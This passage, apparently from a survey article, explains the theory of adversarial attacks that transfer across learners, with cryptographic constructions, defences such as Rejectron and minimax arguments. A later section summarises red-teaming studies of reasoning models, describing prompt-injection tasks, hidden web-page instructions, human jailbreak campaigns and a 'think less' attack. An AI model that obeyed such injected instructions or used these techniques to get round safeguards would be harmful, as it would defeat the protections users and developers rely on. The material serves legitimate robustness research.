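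This freedom can help Bob a good deal. In the threshold task, suppose he knows that Alice always fills her batch from the gap she has found. He can then infer roughly where her gap is from the batch. Since $t$ must lie in both her gap and his own, he can narrow it down almost as well as if he also had her 1,000 examples. A transferable attack must therefore fool Bob even when he uses the batch as a clue.

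### What counts as fooling Bob

In the definition, Alice fools Bob when his error on the batch exceeds $2\varepsilon$, so Bob can be fooled and still answer most inputs correctly. If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, an attack that makes every Bob err on 3% of the batch fools them all, though each still answers 1,552 of the 1,600 inputs correctly. By comparison, the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues made one deep network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits.

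A low threshold suits the theory, which aims to establish whether an attacker can make every learner do noticeably worse than it does on ordinary data. An attack can meet the definition without causing the near-total failure that "fools every learner" can suggest. In their proof sketch for the encrypted task, Głuch and colleagues arrive at an error of about $5\varepsilon$, or 5% if $\varepsilon$ is 1%. With two labels, no attack can guarantee an average error above 50%, because a Bob who answers by tossing coins gets half of any batch right on average.

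Different Bobs may also err on different inputs, so no single input has to fool them all. But the budget limits how much their errors can differ. Suppose three Bobs each err independently on 3% of the batch. A majority vote among them would err on only about 0.26%, far below the 2% threshold. If the three Bobs and the vote fit into $S_B$ gates, the combination is itself a Bob within the budget, and Alice has failed to fool it. An attack that beats every Bob of size $S_B$ must therefore make much smaller Bobs fail on many of the same inputs.

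### An older hypothesis and a newer wording

As Głuch and colleagues report it, Tramèr and colleagues hypothesized in 2017 that if two models both have low error on a task and low robustness to adversarial examples, then adversarial examples made on one transfer to the other. Tramèr and colleagues themselves showed that the hypothesis does not hold in general.

The hypothesis is about models that are already fragile, and it sets no conditions on computing budgets or on whether anyone could detect the inputs. A transferable attack has to beat every Bob within the budget, including any designed to be robust. The invented task with 100 inputs and 100 models, described earlier, is a counterexample to the hypothesis if the attacker may send any input, because those models are accurate and fragile but no adversarial example transfers between them. Głuch and colleagues argue that whether the hypothesis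 holds depends crucially on the computing resources of the attacker and the defender.

Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss describe transferable attacks as adversarial examples that "fool all defenders in a class". The class is still every circuit within a resource bound, but Bob now returns a label and a flag for each input. Transferability requires his expected error to be at least a number $c_{\mathsf{TA}}$, with no reference to $2\varepsilon$. Indistinguishability, the new name for undetectability, requires the expected share of inputs he flags to differ by less than $s_{\mathsf{TA}}$ between Alice's batches and ordinary ones.

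The change can reverse the ranking of two attacks. For example, if $\varepsilon$ is 1%, one attack might always make Bob err on 3% of the batch, while another makes him err on half the batch 10% of the time and on nothing otherwise. Under the 2025 definition the first attack is much better, because it crosses the 2% threshold every time and the second does so only 10% of the time. Under the 2026 definition the second is better, with an expected error of 5% against 3%. Averaging also makes the batch size less important, because Alice can turn an attack with a large batch into an equally strong one with a smaller batch by sending a random selection of the inputs. The 2026 paper states its results for a batch of one.

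The newer paper informally describes Bob as answering the batch "mostly incorrectly", but the formal condition is weaker. $c_{\mathsf{TA}}$ can be anything between 0 and 1, and one corollary sets it to $10\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, Bob could then answer 90% of the inputs correctly and still count as fooled.

Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss also use the name "transferable jailbreaks". Their definition allows for jailbreaks because $h$ now takes an input and an answer and returns whether the answer is valid. A question can therefore have many valid answers, as a request to a chatbot does. The encrypted task of 2025 already needed this extension, because one message has many valid encryptions. Applying the definition to a real chatbot would require an $h$ that sorts every possible reply into acceptable and unacceptable, and nobody has a formal definition of "harmful" to build it from.

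## A learning task on which every learner can be fooled

Głuch and colleagues proved that transferable attacks exist by building a task that has one. They started from an easy geometry problem in which every learner makes its few errors in a predictable region. They then used encryption to hide whether an input comes from that region.

### Points on a circle

The task uses $2^n$ points spaced evenly around a circle, one for each string of $n$ bits, all equally likely. A line through the centre at a random angle divides the points into those labelled +1 on one side and those labelled −1 on the other. A learner sees some labelled points and has to work out where the line is.

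After $K$ examples, the learner can still turn its line slightly in either direction before the line passes an example and mislabels it. The best guess is the middle of this range, which gives an average error of about $1/(2K)$, or 1% with 50 examples and 0.1% with 500. More examples make the errors rarer, but they always lie right beside the two ends of the true line.

An attacker could therefore estimate the line and send points close to it. But these points would cluster in two places on the circle, and Bob would notice, just as he could when Alice sent numbers from the gap in the threshold task.

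### Computing without decrypting

In public-key encryption, anyone who has the public key can encrypt a message, but only the holder of the secret key can decrypt it. Encryption uses random bits, so one message has a vast number of valid ciphertexts (encrypted versions). If it had only one, anyone could check a guess by encrypting it and comparing the ciphertexts. The encryption is secure if no efficient test, even given the public key, can tell encryptions of 0 from encryptions of 1 with more than a negligible advantage over random guessing.

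Fully homomorphic encryption also lets anyone with the public key run any program on an encrypted input and get an encryption of the program's output, without learning the input or the output. For example, a hospital could send encrypted patient records to a cloud company, which could return an encrypted average age that only the hospital can read. Rivest, Adleman and Dertouzos proposed the idea in 1978, and Craig Gentry published the first working scheme in 2009. Głuch and colleagues use a later scheme, which is secure if a certain problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) is hard, so their theorem also depends on that assumption.

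### The mixed task and the attack

The task now uses a random line and a random pair of keys. Every input includes the public key, and neither Alice nor Bob has the secret key. Half of the examples are clear, showing a point and its label as before. The other half show an encrypted point and an encrypted label. An extra bit in each input marks which kind it is. The right answer to an encrypted point is any ciphertext that decrypts to the correct label.

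A learner can label both clear and encrypted points. It estimates the line from the clear examples and labels clear points directly. For an encrypted point, it runs the same classifier on the ciphertext and outputs the resulting label, +1 or −1, in encrypted form without decrypting it. The encryption has to be homomorphic because, with an ordinary scheme, no learner could label the encrypted half, and the task would not be learnable.

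Alice also first estimates the line from her clear examples. Then she tosses a coin for each input in her batch. On heads, she picks a random point close to one end of her estimated line and sends it encrypted. On tails, she sends a clear point from anywhere on the circle.

Bob can't tell this batch from an ordinary one. About half of its points are unencrypted, as in ordinary data, and these are spread evenly around the circle. The encrypted points cluster near the line, but any efficient test that detected this could also tell encryptions of different messages apart, which would break the encryption. Bob can run a program on each ciphertext that measures how far the hidden point is from his estimate of the line, but the output is encrypted too. He also can't use the batch as a clue to where the line is, although a similar trick helped him in the threshold task.

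Głuch and colleagues stress that this construction needs both clear and encrypted examples. If every example were encrypted, Alice could still learn an accurate classifier that runs on ciphertexts, but she couldn't see where the line is and so couldn't choose points near it. If every example were clear, Bob would see that her points were bunched near the line.

### The numbers for an error level of 1%

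If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, Alice needs to push Bob's error above 2%. In the proof sketch, she uses on the order of $1/\varepsilon = 100$ examples. About 50 are clear, which gives her line an average error of about 1%. She draws her encrypted points from short arcs at the two ends of her line, which together cover about 1% of the circle.

Bob's budget is on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ = 10,000 gates. If reading an example takes 20 of them, he can read at most 500. Even if all 500 were clear, his average error would be about 0.1%. This makes him ten times as accurate as Alice on ordinary data. But his errors all lie beside the true line, inside the arcs from which Alice draws. He is wrong on 0.1% of the circle and her arcs cover 1% of it, so he errs on about 10% of her encrypted points. She sends an encrypted point only half of the time, which brings his error on the whole batch to about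 5%:

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{10\varepsilon^2}{\varepsilon} = 5\varepsilon > 2\varepsilon.$$

Alice wins with the smaller budget because she only has to find roughly where the hard points are, without labeling them. She doesn't know the right answers to her own inputs and would do much worse on them than Bob does. To get his error on her batch down to 2%, Bob would need an overall error of 0.04%, which takes about 1,250 clear examples, or 2,500 in total. At 20 gates per example, he would need 50,000 gates. With that many, he would escape the attack, which fools only learners within the stated budget.

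These figures are only orders of magnitude. A line fitted to 50 clear examples will often miss the true one by more than the width of the arcs, so in the full proof Alice draws $900/\varepsilon$ examples, or 90,000. The formal theorem allows her $1{,}000/\varepsilon^{1.3}$ gates and Bob $1/(100\varepsilon^2)$. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, Alice has about 400,000 gates and Bob has 100, which is too few for him to learn the task. Bob's allowance grows faster than Alice's as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, and it overtakes hers when $\varepsilon$ falls below about $7 \times 10^{-8}$. The proof therefore gives Alice, the attacker, fewer gates than Bob only on tasks that people can learn to about one error in 14 million inputs.

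### Versions with one right answer

One objection to this example is that an encrypted point has many right answers, while the general theorem of Głuch and colleagues covers only tasks with a single right label per input. Strictly speaking, the example therefore doesn't show that the theorem needs transferable attacks as a third option beside watermarks and defences. The example is also unusual because Bob can produce right answers to encrypted points, but nobody without the secret key can check them. In a task with two labels, anyone who can find the right label can also check a proposed one.

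Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss removed this objection with a simpler task. An ordinary input consists of a public key, a visible bit and an encryption of the same bit. The label is that bit, so a learner can read it off the input and never err. To attack, Alice sends a random visible bit with an encryption of another random bit. The true label is the encrypted bit, so Bob can do no better than guess and errs half of the time. He can't spot the mismatched inputs because that would also require breaking the encryption. This attack is far stronger than the one on the circle task, and it needs only ordinary public-key encryption, which is a weaker assumption than homomorphic encryption.

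The new task avoids the circle task's weakness but is artificial in a different way. In ordinary data the visible bit always matches the encrypted one, so the label of a mismatched input is purely the designers' choice. If they had defined the label as the visible bit, Bob would always be right and this attack would fail. In the circle task, every point Alice sends could turn up in ordinary data, and the same line determines every point's label.

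The same method can add a transferable attack to any task with two labels. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss attach an encryption of 0 to every ordinary input and define the true label to flip if the attached bit is 1. If the task is to tell cats from dogs, every ordinary photograph comes with an encrypted 0, which leaves its label unchanged. Alice takes an ordinary photograph and attaches an encryption of a random bit instead. Bob can't read the bit, so he can't know whether the right answer is "cat" or "dog". The attack works on this extended task, but that is not evidence that plain photographs have a transferable attack, because their labels don't depend on a hidden bit.

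### Why cryptography is hard to avoid

All of these examples depend on encryption. Głuch and colleagues argue that this is no coincidence, because they also proved a converse, that any task with a transferable attack yields a cryptographic object as long as Bob's budget is at least as large as Alice's.

Cryptographers call two data sources an EFID pair if they are efficiently samplable, statistically far apart, and computationally indistinguishable, meaning that no test within a given budget can tell them apart. Here, one source produces ordinary batches and the other produces Alice's. A circuit of Alice's size can produce either kind of batch, and the undetectability condition guarantees that no circuit within Bob's budget can tell them apart.

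It remains to show that the sources are far apart. The usual measure is total variation distance, which is 0 if two sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same output. It equals the largest difference in flag rates that any test could achieve with unlimited computing power. A test that uses the true labels to check a model's error on the batch therefore counts here, although Bob can't run it. From this test, Głuch and colleagues derive a distance of at least

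$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(p + c - 1 - e^{-\varepsilon q/3}\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the learner reaches error $\varepsilon$, $c$ is the probability that Alice fools Bob, and $q$ is the batch size. In the encrypted circle task, $p$ and $c$ are both 0.9 and $q$ is $16/\varepsilon$, so the distance is at least 0.40. But no efficient test can separate the two sources by more than a negligible amount.

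The converse proves little about weak attacks. With the general theorem's $c$ of 1/8, the formula guarantees a distance of only about 0.05, far below the gap of almost 40 percentage points in flag rates that the theorem allows. Making two sources that close requires no cryptography. The claim that transferable attacks imply cryptography is therefore about strong attacks, which usually succeed and are nearly impossible to detect.

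Even a strong attack doesn't automatically give a pseudorandom generator, which is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can tell from random bits. Oded Goldreich showed in 1990 that EFID pairs in the usual sense exist exactly when pseudorandom generators do. But the usual construction needs programs that can sample both sources from random bits alone, and the sources here also need examples from the task. If the examples are photographs labeled by people, there may be no small circuit that can produce them. Głuch and colleagues leave open whether a pseudorandom generator follows in some other way.

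Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss recount an earlier result of the same kind. Degwekar and colleagues proved in 2019 that if efficient robust learning fails in certain settings, a cryptographic primitive must exist. That work was about small perturbations of ordinary inputs.

The converse is a good answer to the complaint that a more natural example would not have needed cryptography. But it doesn't show that natural tasks have transferable attacks. A strong transferable attack on photographs would require a small circuit to produce batches of pictures that differ substantially from ordinary batches in a way that no circuit in Bob's much larger class could detect. Neither paper shows whether this is possible.

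### Tasks with a guaranteed defence

For some tasks, a transferable attack is provably impossible. The relevant measure is the VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension of a class of rules, which is the size of the largest set of points that the rules can label in every possible way. Threshold rules have VC dimension 1, because a threshold can give any single number either label but can never label the smaller of two numbers 1 and the larger 0. Lines through the centre of a circle have VC dimension 2. As a line makes a full turn, each point's label flips twice, so three points receive at most six of their eight possible labellings. When a class has a low VC dimension, a rule from the class that fits a moderate number of examples will almost certainly be right on most new inputs.

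Głuch and colleagues proved that tasks of bounded VC dimension have an adversarial defence, provided that Bob can search the class of rules efficiently. In a defence, Bob publishes an accurate model, which Alice can study before she sends her batch. The model answers the batch, and Bob can also raise an alarm, though he must rarely do so for ordinary batches. For any batch Alice sends, either the model gets most of it right or Bob raises the alarm with high probability. This rules out a transferable attack on any Bob large enough to run the defence. If Alice often pushed his error above the threshold, the alarm would go off much more often for her batches than for ordinary ones, which would make hers detectable.

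Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss describe an especially simple defence for the threshold task. Bob keeps his training examples and checks whether both labels would be consistent with them for each new number. If so, the number lies in his gap and he flags it, which rarely happens with ordinary numbers. This check catches every number his model gets wrong, because the model's label and the true label are both consistent with his examples. Alice cannot get around it with any amount of computing power.

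More complicated classes need a defence that uses the whole batch. Głuch and colleagues build theirs on an algorithm called Rejectron, which Shafi Goldwasser, Adam Tauman Kalai, Yael Tauman Kalai and Omar Montasser introduced in *Beyond Perturbations* (2020). Rejectron receives labelled training examples and a batch of unlabelled test inputs, and it may decline to label some of the batch. It fits a rule $f$ to the training examples, then looks for another rule in the class that agrees with $f$ on all the training examples but disagrees with it on as much of the batch as possible. It rejects the inputs on which the two rules disagree, and repeats the search on the rest until no such rule disagrees with $f$ on more than a small fraction of the batch. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023), a thesis that restates the algorithm, notes that every round rejects more than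 this fraction. If the fraction is 1%, there can be at most 100 rounds.

This works because the true rule fits all the training examples, so it is itself a possible rival. If $f$ were wrong on many of the remaining inputs, the true rule would disagree with $f$ on those inputs. The search would then find the true rule or a rival that disagreed even more, and Rejectron would keep rejecting inputs. On an ordinary batch, rules that fit the training examples nearly always agree with one another, so Rejectron rejects little.

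Głuch and colleagues used the rejections as an alarm. Bob publishes $f$, runs the rest of Rejectron when the batch arrives, and raises the alarm if it rejects more than $2\varepsilon/3$ of the inputs. Ignoring logarithmic factors, he needs roughly $d/\varepsilon^3$ training examples, where $d$ is the VC dimension, and a batch of the same size. At an error level of 1%, that means millions of examples even for a small class. But the defence works even against an attacker with unlimited computing power.

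The condition that Bob can search the class efficiently is essential. When the VC dimension is low, a moderate number of examples is enough to determine the rule fairly well, but finding that rule may still take an enormous amount of computation. In the task with the visible and encrypted bits, if a pair of keys takes up $k$ bits, there are at most $2^k$ possible rules. Since $2^k$ rules can't label more than $k$ points in every possible way, the VC dimension is at most $k$, which may be only a few thousand. But one of the rivals Rejectron would have to find is the true rule, which contains the secret key. Bob has all the data he needs, and with unlimited computing power he could try every key, find the right one and catch Alice, but he can't defend himself this way if he can't break the encryption.

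## When more computing power makes an attack transferable

In the encrypted tasks, Alice wins because the task hides something from Bob. Two general theorems cover every learnable classification task, including those without encryption. In these theorems, an attack's strength comes from computing power. If Alice has far more of it than Bob, she may be able to combine many attacks, each of which works against some defenders, into one that works against all of them.

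### Combining attacks

Suppose Alice has three attacks and Bob has three possible defences. Defence 1 stops only attack 1, defence 2 stops only attack 2, and defence 3 stops only attack 3. If Alice knows which defence Bob uses, she can always win. If she doesn't, any single attack she settles on might fail completely. But if she picks one of the three at random, she has a two-in-three chance of beating whichever defence Bob uses, even if he knows her plan.

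This is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Write it as a table $M$ with a row $i$ for each attack and a column $j$ for each defence. The entry $M_{ij}$ is what Alice pays Bob, here 1 if the defence stops the attack and 0 if it doesn't. A mixed strategy is a set of probabilities, $p$ for Alice's attacks or $q$ for Bob's defences. Let $M(p, j)$ be the average payment when Alice draws her attack from $p$ and Bob uses defence $j$, and $M(i, q)$ the average when Alice uses attack $i$ and Bob draws his defence from $q$. In 1928 John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem:

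$$\min_{p} \max_{j} M(p, j) = \max_{q} \min_{i} M(i, q).$$

On the left, Alice announces her mixture and Bob picks his best reply. On the right, Bob announces his mixture and Alice replies. The two sides are equal, so neither player loses anything by going first. Their common value, 1/3 in the example, is called the value of the game.

The theorem implies that if Alice has a good reply to every mixture of defences, then she has one mixture of attacks that is good against every defence. A circuit can contain all the attacks and use random bits to choose among them, so the mixture counts as a single attack under the formal definition.

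The condition must hold for mixtures of models as well as single models. In the invented task with 100 inputs and 100 models, Alice has a perfect attack on each model but no good reply to a Bob who picks a model at random, so she has no attack that works on every defender.

### Why the mixture costs the square

When the players' strategies are circuits, the table is finite but enormous. The best mixture might give some probability to so many circuits that no circuit of reasonable size could contain them all. Lipton and Young (1994), in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, proved that a small mixture is nearly as good. (Althöfer found the same result independently.) If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the opponent has $c$ strategies, Alice can come within $\epsilon$ of the value by choosing with equal probability among

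$$k \geq \frac{\ln c}{2\epsilon^2}$$

attacks. Against a million defenders, with $\epsilon = 0.1$, she needs 691 attacks. Against a trillion, she needs only 1,382.

To prove this, we draw $k$ attacks at random from the best mixture. Against any one defender, their average payoff will probably be close to the full mixture's. The chance that this defender does better than the value by $\epsilon$ or more is at most $e^{-2k\epsilon^2}$, which is below $1/c$ once $k$ passes the threshold. With $c$ defenders, the expected number who do that well is less than one. The actual number in any draw is whole, so it must be zero for at least one draw, and the $k$ attacks in that draw work against every defender.

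The size of Alice's mixture depends on the number of possible defenders. We can describe a circuit of $s$ gates by listing each gate's type and the gates that feed into it. Naming one of $s$ gates takes about $\log s$ bits, so the whole description takes about $s \log s$ bits, and there are roughly $2^{s \log s}$ circuits. Alice needs about as many attacks as the logarithm of this number, which is about $s \log s$. If each attack has $s$ gates, the mixture has about $s^2$ gates, ignoring logarithms. An attacker with $S$ gates can therefore hope to beat every defender with about $\sqrt{S}$ gates, which is the quadratic gap.

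The constants are large. For $s = 1{,}000$, describing each gate with 22 bits gives $\ln c \approx 15{,}000$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the mixture then needs about 760,000 attacks, with 760 million gates in total, which is about 760 times $s^2$.

Bob can also mix defences in the same way and with the same extra computing power, so that extra power helps whichever side has the advantage in the game between small circuits. The proof gives no method for finding the right mixture for either side. A later algorithm finds one from the table of payoffs, but a table with $2^{22{,}000}$ columns is far too large to write down.

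One of Lipton and Young's own applications comes close to a transferable attack. It concerns yes-or-no problems about strings of $n$ bits, with a circuit's size measured by the number of bits needed to describe it. If every circuit that solves such a problem without error has size at least $27ns$, then there is a list of $9s$ inputs such that every circuit of size $s$ gets at least a sixth of them wrong. A defender can store the answer to any single input, but $s$ bits are too few to store $9s$ answers. The list isn't a transferable attack in the formal sense, because the inputs need not look ordinary and the problem need not be learnable.

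### Watermark, defence or transferable attack

In 2025, Głuch and colleagues used such a game to prove that every learnable classification task has at least one of a watermark, an adversarial defence or a transferable attack.

Their watermark is a way to prove that someone copied a model. Alice trains an accurate model and prepares a secret batch of inputs on which it errs. If she suspects that Bob is using a copy, she sends him the batch and counts his mistakes. The definition has four conditions:

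- Correctness: Alice's model has an error of at most $\varepsilon$ on ordinary data.
- Uniqueness: someone with a budget as large as Alice's can answer the batch with an error of at most $2\varepsilon$ without using her model, so she won't accuse an honest developer.
- Unremovability: every Bob within a smaller budget errs on more than $2\varepsilon$ of the batch, even if he has her model and tries to remove the watermark.
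- Undetectability: no Bob within the smaller budget can tell the batch from ordinary inputs.

A watermark and a transferable attack both use inputs that fool Bob without looking suspicious. However, a Bob with as much computing power as Alice can correctly answer the watermark's inputs but not the transferable attack's.

In the proof, Alice's strategies are circuits that produce a model and a batch. Bob's are circuits that receive both, label the batch and may raise an alarm. If the value of the game favours Bob, he can build a defence by training and publishing an accurate model, then running his near-optimal mixture of circuits on any batch he receives. He raises the alarm if the mixture does, or if its labels differ from the model's on too much of the batch. If the value favours Alice, her mixture produces batches that no small circuit of Bob's can label well or detect. She has a watermark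 if some circuit with her larger computing budget can label them well, and a transferable attack if none can.

A watermark or a defence with a budget of $S$ holds against opponents whose budget is slightly less than $\sqrt{S}/\log S$, while the transferable attack works against Bobs as large as Alice. A task can also have more than one of the three. Głuch and colleagues built tasks that have a watermark and whose low VC dimension also guarantees a defence. Both are possible because the watermark is secure only against very small Bobs, with at most $d/100$ gates for VC dimension $d$, and the defence needs many more gates.

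Głuch and colleagues draw a rule of thumb from the theorem. If a task has a defence, a defender needs about $T^2$ operations to build one against an attacker who uses $T$. The researchers therefore take a defender's failure after $T^2$ operations as evidence that the task has a transferable attack. This evidence is weak, because the defender may have missed a good defence. Following the rule also takes a lot of computing. A defender who uses $10^{26}$ operations, about the scale of a very large AI training run, would get a guarantee only against attackers who use about $10^{13}$, which a modern graphics chip can do in about a second.

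### An attack or a defence for every classification task

The October 2026 version of *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* removes the watermark from the list of alternatives. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss proved, without any cryptographic assumption, that every learnable classification task has either a transferable attack of size about $S$ against defenders of size about $\sqrt{S}$, or an adversarial defence of size about $S$ against attackers of size about $\sqrt{S}$. One of the two must exist for at least half of all input lengths.

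The 2025 theorem already implied a weaker version of this result, since a watermark's batches also fool small defenders and can serve as a transferable attack against them. The new proof gives a much tighter bound. For an attack that makes Bob err at least 10% of the time, the older argument guarantees only that his flag rates on attack inputs and ordinary inputs differ by less than 80 percentage points, while the new proof guarantees a difference of less than one percentage point.

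In the new game, Bob's payoff is the probability that he labels Alice's input correctly, plus a measure of how well his flags separate her inputs from ordinary ones. If the game's value is low, Alice's mixture keeps both parts of the payoff low against every small Bob, as a transferable attack must. If the value is high, Bob publishes an accurate model, tosses a coin and keeps the result secret. On heads, he flags the inputs that his mixture of defences flags. On tails, he flags the inputs on which the mixture and the published model disagree. An input that fools the model must get past both checks. If the mixture doesn't flag it, the mixture tends to label it correctly and so disagrees with the model, which gets the input flagged on tails.

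Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss call the theorem "good news either way", because either we can use the defence or there is no point in trying harder with the same resources. But the defence it guarantees can be very weak. With their simplest choice of parameters and an ordinary error of 1%, an attacker may still fool the published model up to 25% of the time without changing how often Bob flags inputs. Doing better than that requires changing Bob's flag rate, but perhaps by only 0.005 percentage points. If Bob flags about half of ordinary inputs, which the definition allows, he would need hundreds of millions of inputs to tell such a change from chance.

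### When an input has many right answers

Bob's second check works because two correct labels must agree. In a generative task, an input can have many valid answers, such as different translations of a sentence, so a disagreement doesn't show that either answer is wrong. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss constructed a generative task that has neither a transferable attack nor an adversarial defence when the gap is slightly smaller than quadratic.

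The task is based on a long calculation that running steps in parallel can't speed up much. Each input gives the state of the calculation after $\ell$ steps, with a short proof that the state is correct. The number $\ell$ is the input's level. A valid answer is a state at least $\sqrt{\ell}$ steps further on, with its own proof. For example, an input at level 10,000 needs an answer at level 10,100 or higher. Almost all ordinary inputs have very low levels, and half are encrypted, which hides the level.

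Suppose Bob's training budget lets him run a million steps. He publishes a model that stores some of the states he reached and answers each input with a later state. This model is almost never wrong on ordinary inputs. To attack it, Alice gives it an input at a low level, feeds its answer back in as the next input, and repeats. If every answer were valid, she would pass level 1,000,000 after about 2,000 rounds. The model can't go much beyond the states Bob computed in training, so at some point it fails. Alice encrypts the input it failed on. She sends this encrypted input half of the time and an ordinary unencrypted input the other half. The published model errs on at least about a quarter of what she sends, and Bob's flags can't separate her inputs from ordinary ones.

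Bob can beat this attack by computing after he sees the input. If he receives an input at level 1,000,000, he takes the state it contains and continues the calculation for 1,000 steps. If the input is encrypted, he does the same under homomorphic encryption, without learning the level. Alice can't produce an input at a level much higher than her computation and Bob's training could reach, so a few thousand steps are enough. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss call this an active adversarial defence. With it, Bob answers almost every input correctly and never has to flag one.

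The active defence also rules out a transferable attack, because a Bob with a budget of about $\sqrt{S}$ can use it to withstand every attacker with a budget of about $S$. So no attack in this task beats every defender, even though each published model has an attack that beats it.

The comparison depends on limiting how much computing the published model may use for each answer, in the example to far less than 1,000 steps. Without the limit, Bob could publish the active procedure as his model, and the two defences would not differ. The theorem is therefore more about how much a defender computes for each input than about whether the defender's program stays fixed.

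A second task depends on data instead of computing steps. Its levels count digital signatures that a party can collect only from examples. If Bob draws 10,000 examples in training, he keeps 2,500 signatures. An attacker limited to 2,500 examples can then send inputs up to level 2,500. A valid answer at that level needs 2,550 signatures, so Bob draws 400 fresh examples after the input arrives, takes the 50 signatures he lacks from them and answers correctly. A fixed model cannot collect more signatures, and an attacker can find an input on which it fails.

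Both constructions rely on strong cryptographic assumptions. The first requires calculations that parallel computing can't speed up much and a way to update a short proof of correctness after every step (incrementally verifiable computation). The second requires unforgeable signatures and succinct zero-knowledge proofs, which let Bob prove he has 2,550 signatures without revealing them. Both also use identity-based fully homomorphic encryption, in which many identities share one set of public parameters but each has its own secret key. Alice needs this encryption to test Bob's model on encrypted inputs that she can decrypt, since the model might do better on encrypted inputs than on unencrypted ones.

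Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss leave open whether every learnable generative task has an attack or a defence when the gap is quadratic or larger, and whether some classification task has neither when the gap is smaller.

### Detecting an attack and correcting its effect

In the paper's first version, *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) described the contrast differently. They compared a defender who detects adversarial inputs with one who mitigates them by answering correctly despite the attack. They proved that the two defences are equivalent for classification. Using the signature-based assumptions above, they also constructed a generative task for which mitigation is possible but detection is not. Mitigation for that task takes far fewer examples than training.

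A classifier that can correct an attack can also detect it. Bob compares the corrected label with the label from his original model, and if they differ, one of them is wrong. The 2026 paper uses the same idea to turn any active defence for a classification task into an ordinary one that needs about as much computation as the active defence's training and inference together. But in a generative task, Bob may have a good new answer and still not know whether the old one was bad.

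### More reasoning in real models

Experiments on reasoning models, language models that work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering, partly motivated Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested two early models of this kind from OpenAI, o1-preview and o1-mini. They asked the models for different amounts of reasoning and gave them no special training against the attacks.

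Many of the tests used arithmetic, where anyone can check whether an attack succeeded. The model had to solve a problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker wanted the model to answer 42, or the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. Some attacks filled the passage with examples of the wrong behaviour. In others, a second language model made up to 25 attempts and learned from its failures. At any fixed attack strength, the success rate fell towards zero as the model did more reasoning. It sometimes rose first, probably because a model that barely reasons can't follow the attacker's more complicated instructions.

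More reasoning also helped against instructions hidden in a web page, and in most settings the attack's success rate fell to zero. Zaremba and colleagues also tested images that other researchers had altered to fool Google's Bard. Those images had also fooled OpenAI's GPT-4V 45% of the time. A vision-capable version of o1 labelled more of them correctly when it reasoned for longer. Longer reasoning also improved its results on the unaltered originals, so some of the gain may come from better image recognition in general.

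The most direct evidence about transfer comes from a test in which forty people attacked o1-preview without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They produced 20 successful jailbreaks for each of five levels of reasoning. The researchers then tested each level against the 80 jailbreaks made for the other four.

| Level of reasoning | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
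| Average attempts per successful jailbreak | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success rate of jailbreaks from other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The difference between 36% and 19% is about 14 jailbreaks out of 80, which is probably more than chance, but the top three levels are practically the same. The comparison also favours the higher levels somewhat. The lowest level faced only jailbreaks that had beaten a model with more reasoning, and the highest faced only those that had beaten a model with less. (These two levels had 60 of their 80 jailbreaks in common.)

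Zaremba and colleagues report several exceptions. More reasoning made little difference on requests where the rules themselves were unclear. The attacking model could remove the harmful intent from a request and ask for general information instead, and the automatic judge often counted the reply as a successful attack although it may not have broken any rule. An attack called "think less" made the model, especially o1-mini, easier to fool by getting it to reason less. Very long reasoning was also associated with failure. At all but the lowest level of reasoning, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases, apparently because the model got stuck in unproductive loops. Attackers who could set the numbers that represent words inside the model to any value soon reached a success rate of nearly 100%.

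*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) later found similar robustness gains in smaller open models such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3. But when the attacker could access the intermediate reasoning, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra inference-time compute helps most when a model is already fairly robust, and that training on attacked data increases the benefit.

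### How well the theorem fits the experiments

The theorem and the experiments both support the claim that computing after the input arrives can protect a defender, but otherwise they support each other only weakly. The theorem covers every attacker within a budget, but only on tasks constructed to prove it. The experiments used real models, but an attack success rate near zero applies only to the attacks tried by Zaremba and colleagues, who say that stronger ones may exist.

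The mechanisms also differ. A reasoning model uses its trained weights at every step, whereas the active defence for the step-by-step task ignores the published model and calculates its answer from the input. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss acknowledge that this defence resembles a separate certified computation more than a model that reasons for longer. They leave open whether any task requires a robust defender to reuse the trained model.

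The experiments also had their clearest successes on arithmetic, where each problem has one right answer. The theorem's separation can't occur on such tasks, because a defender can get similar protection from an ordinary defence by putting the extra computation into the flagging rule. Among the tasks with many acceptable answers, more reasoning helped little on the misuse requests. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem assumes a precise rule for deciding whether an answer is valid, and the misuse requests had no such rule.

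Older evidence also suggests that defences that compute at inference time don't always help. According to Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, Croce and colleagues tested several such defences for image classifiers in 2022, using attacks adapted to each one. None was more robust than a fixed model, and all of them increased the computation needed to run the classifier.

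## Why separately trained models make the same mistakes, and when they do not

An adversarial image made on one real network often fools another, and the theorems on transferable attacks don't explain why. The two networks start training from different random weights and may also differ in architecture and training data. Most explanations attribute the transfer to something the networks share despite these differences.

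### Gradients that point the same way

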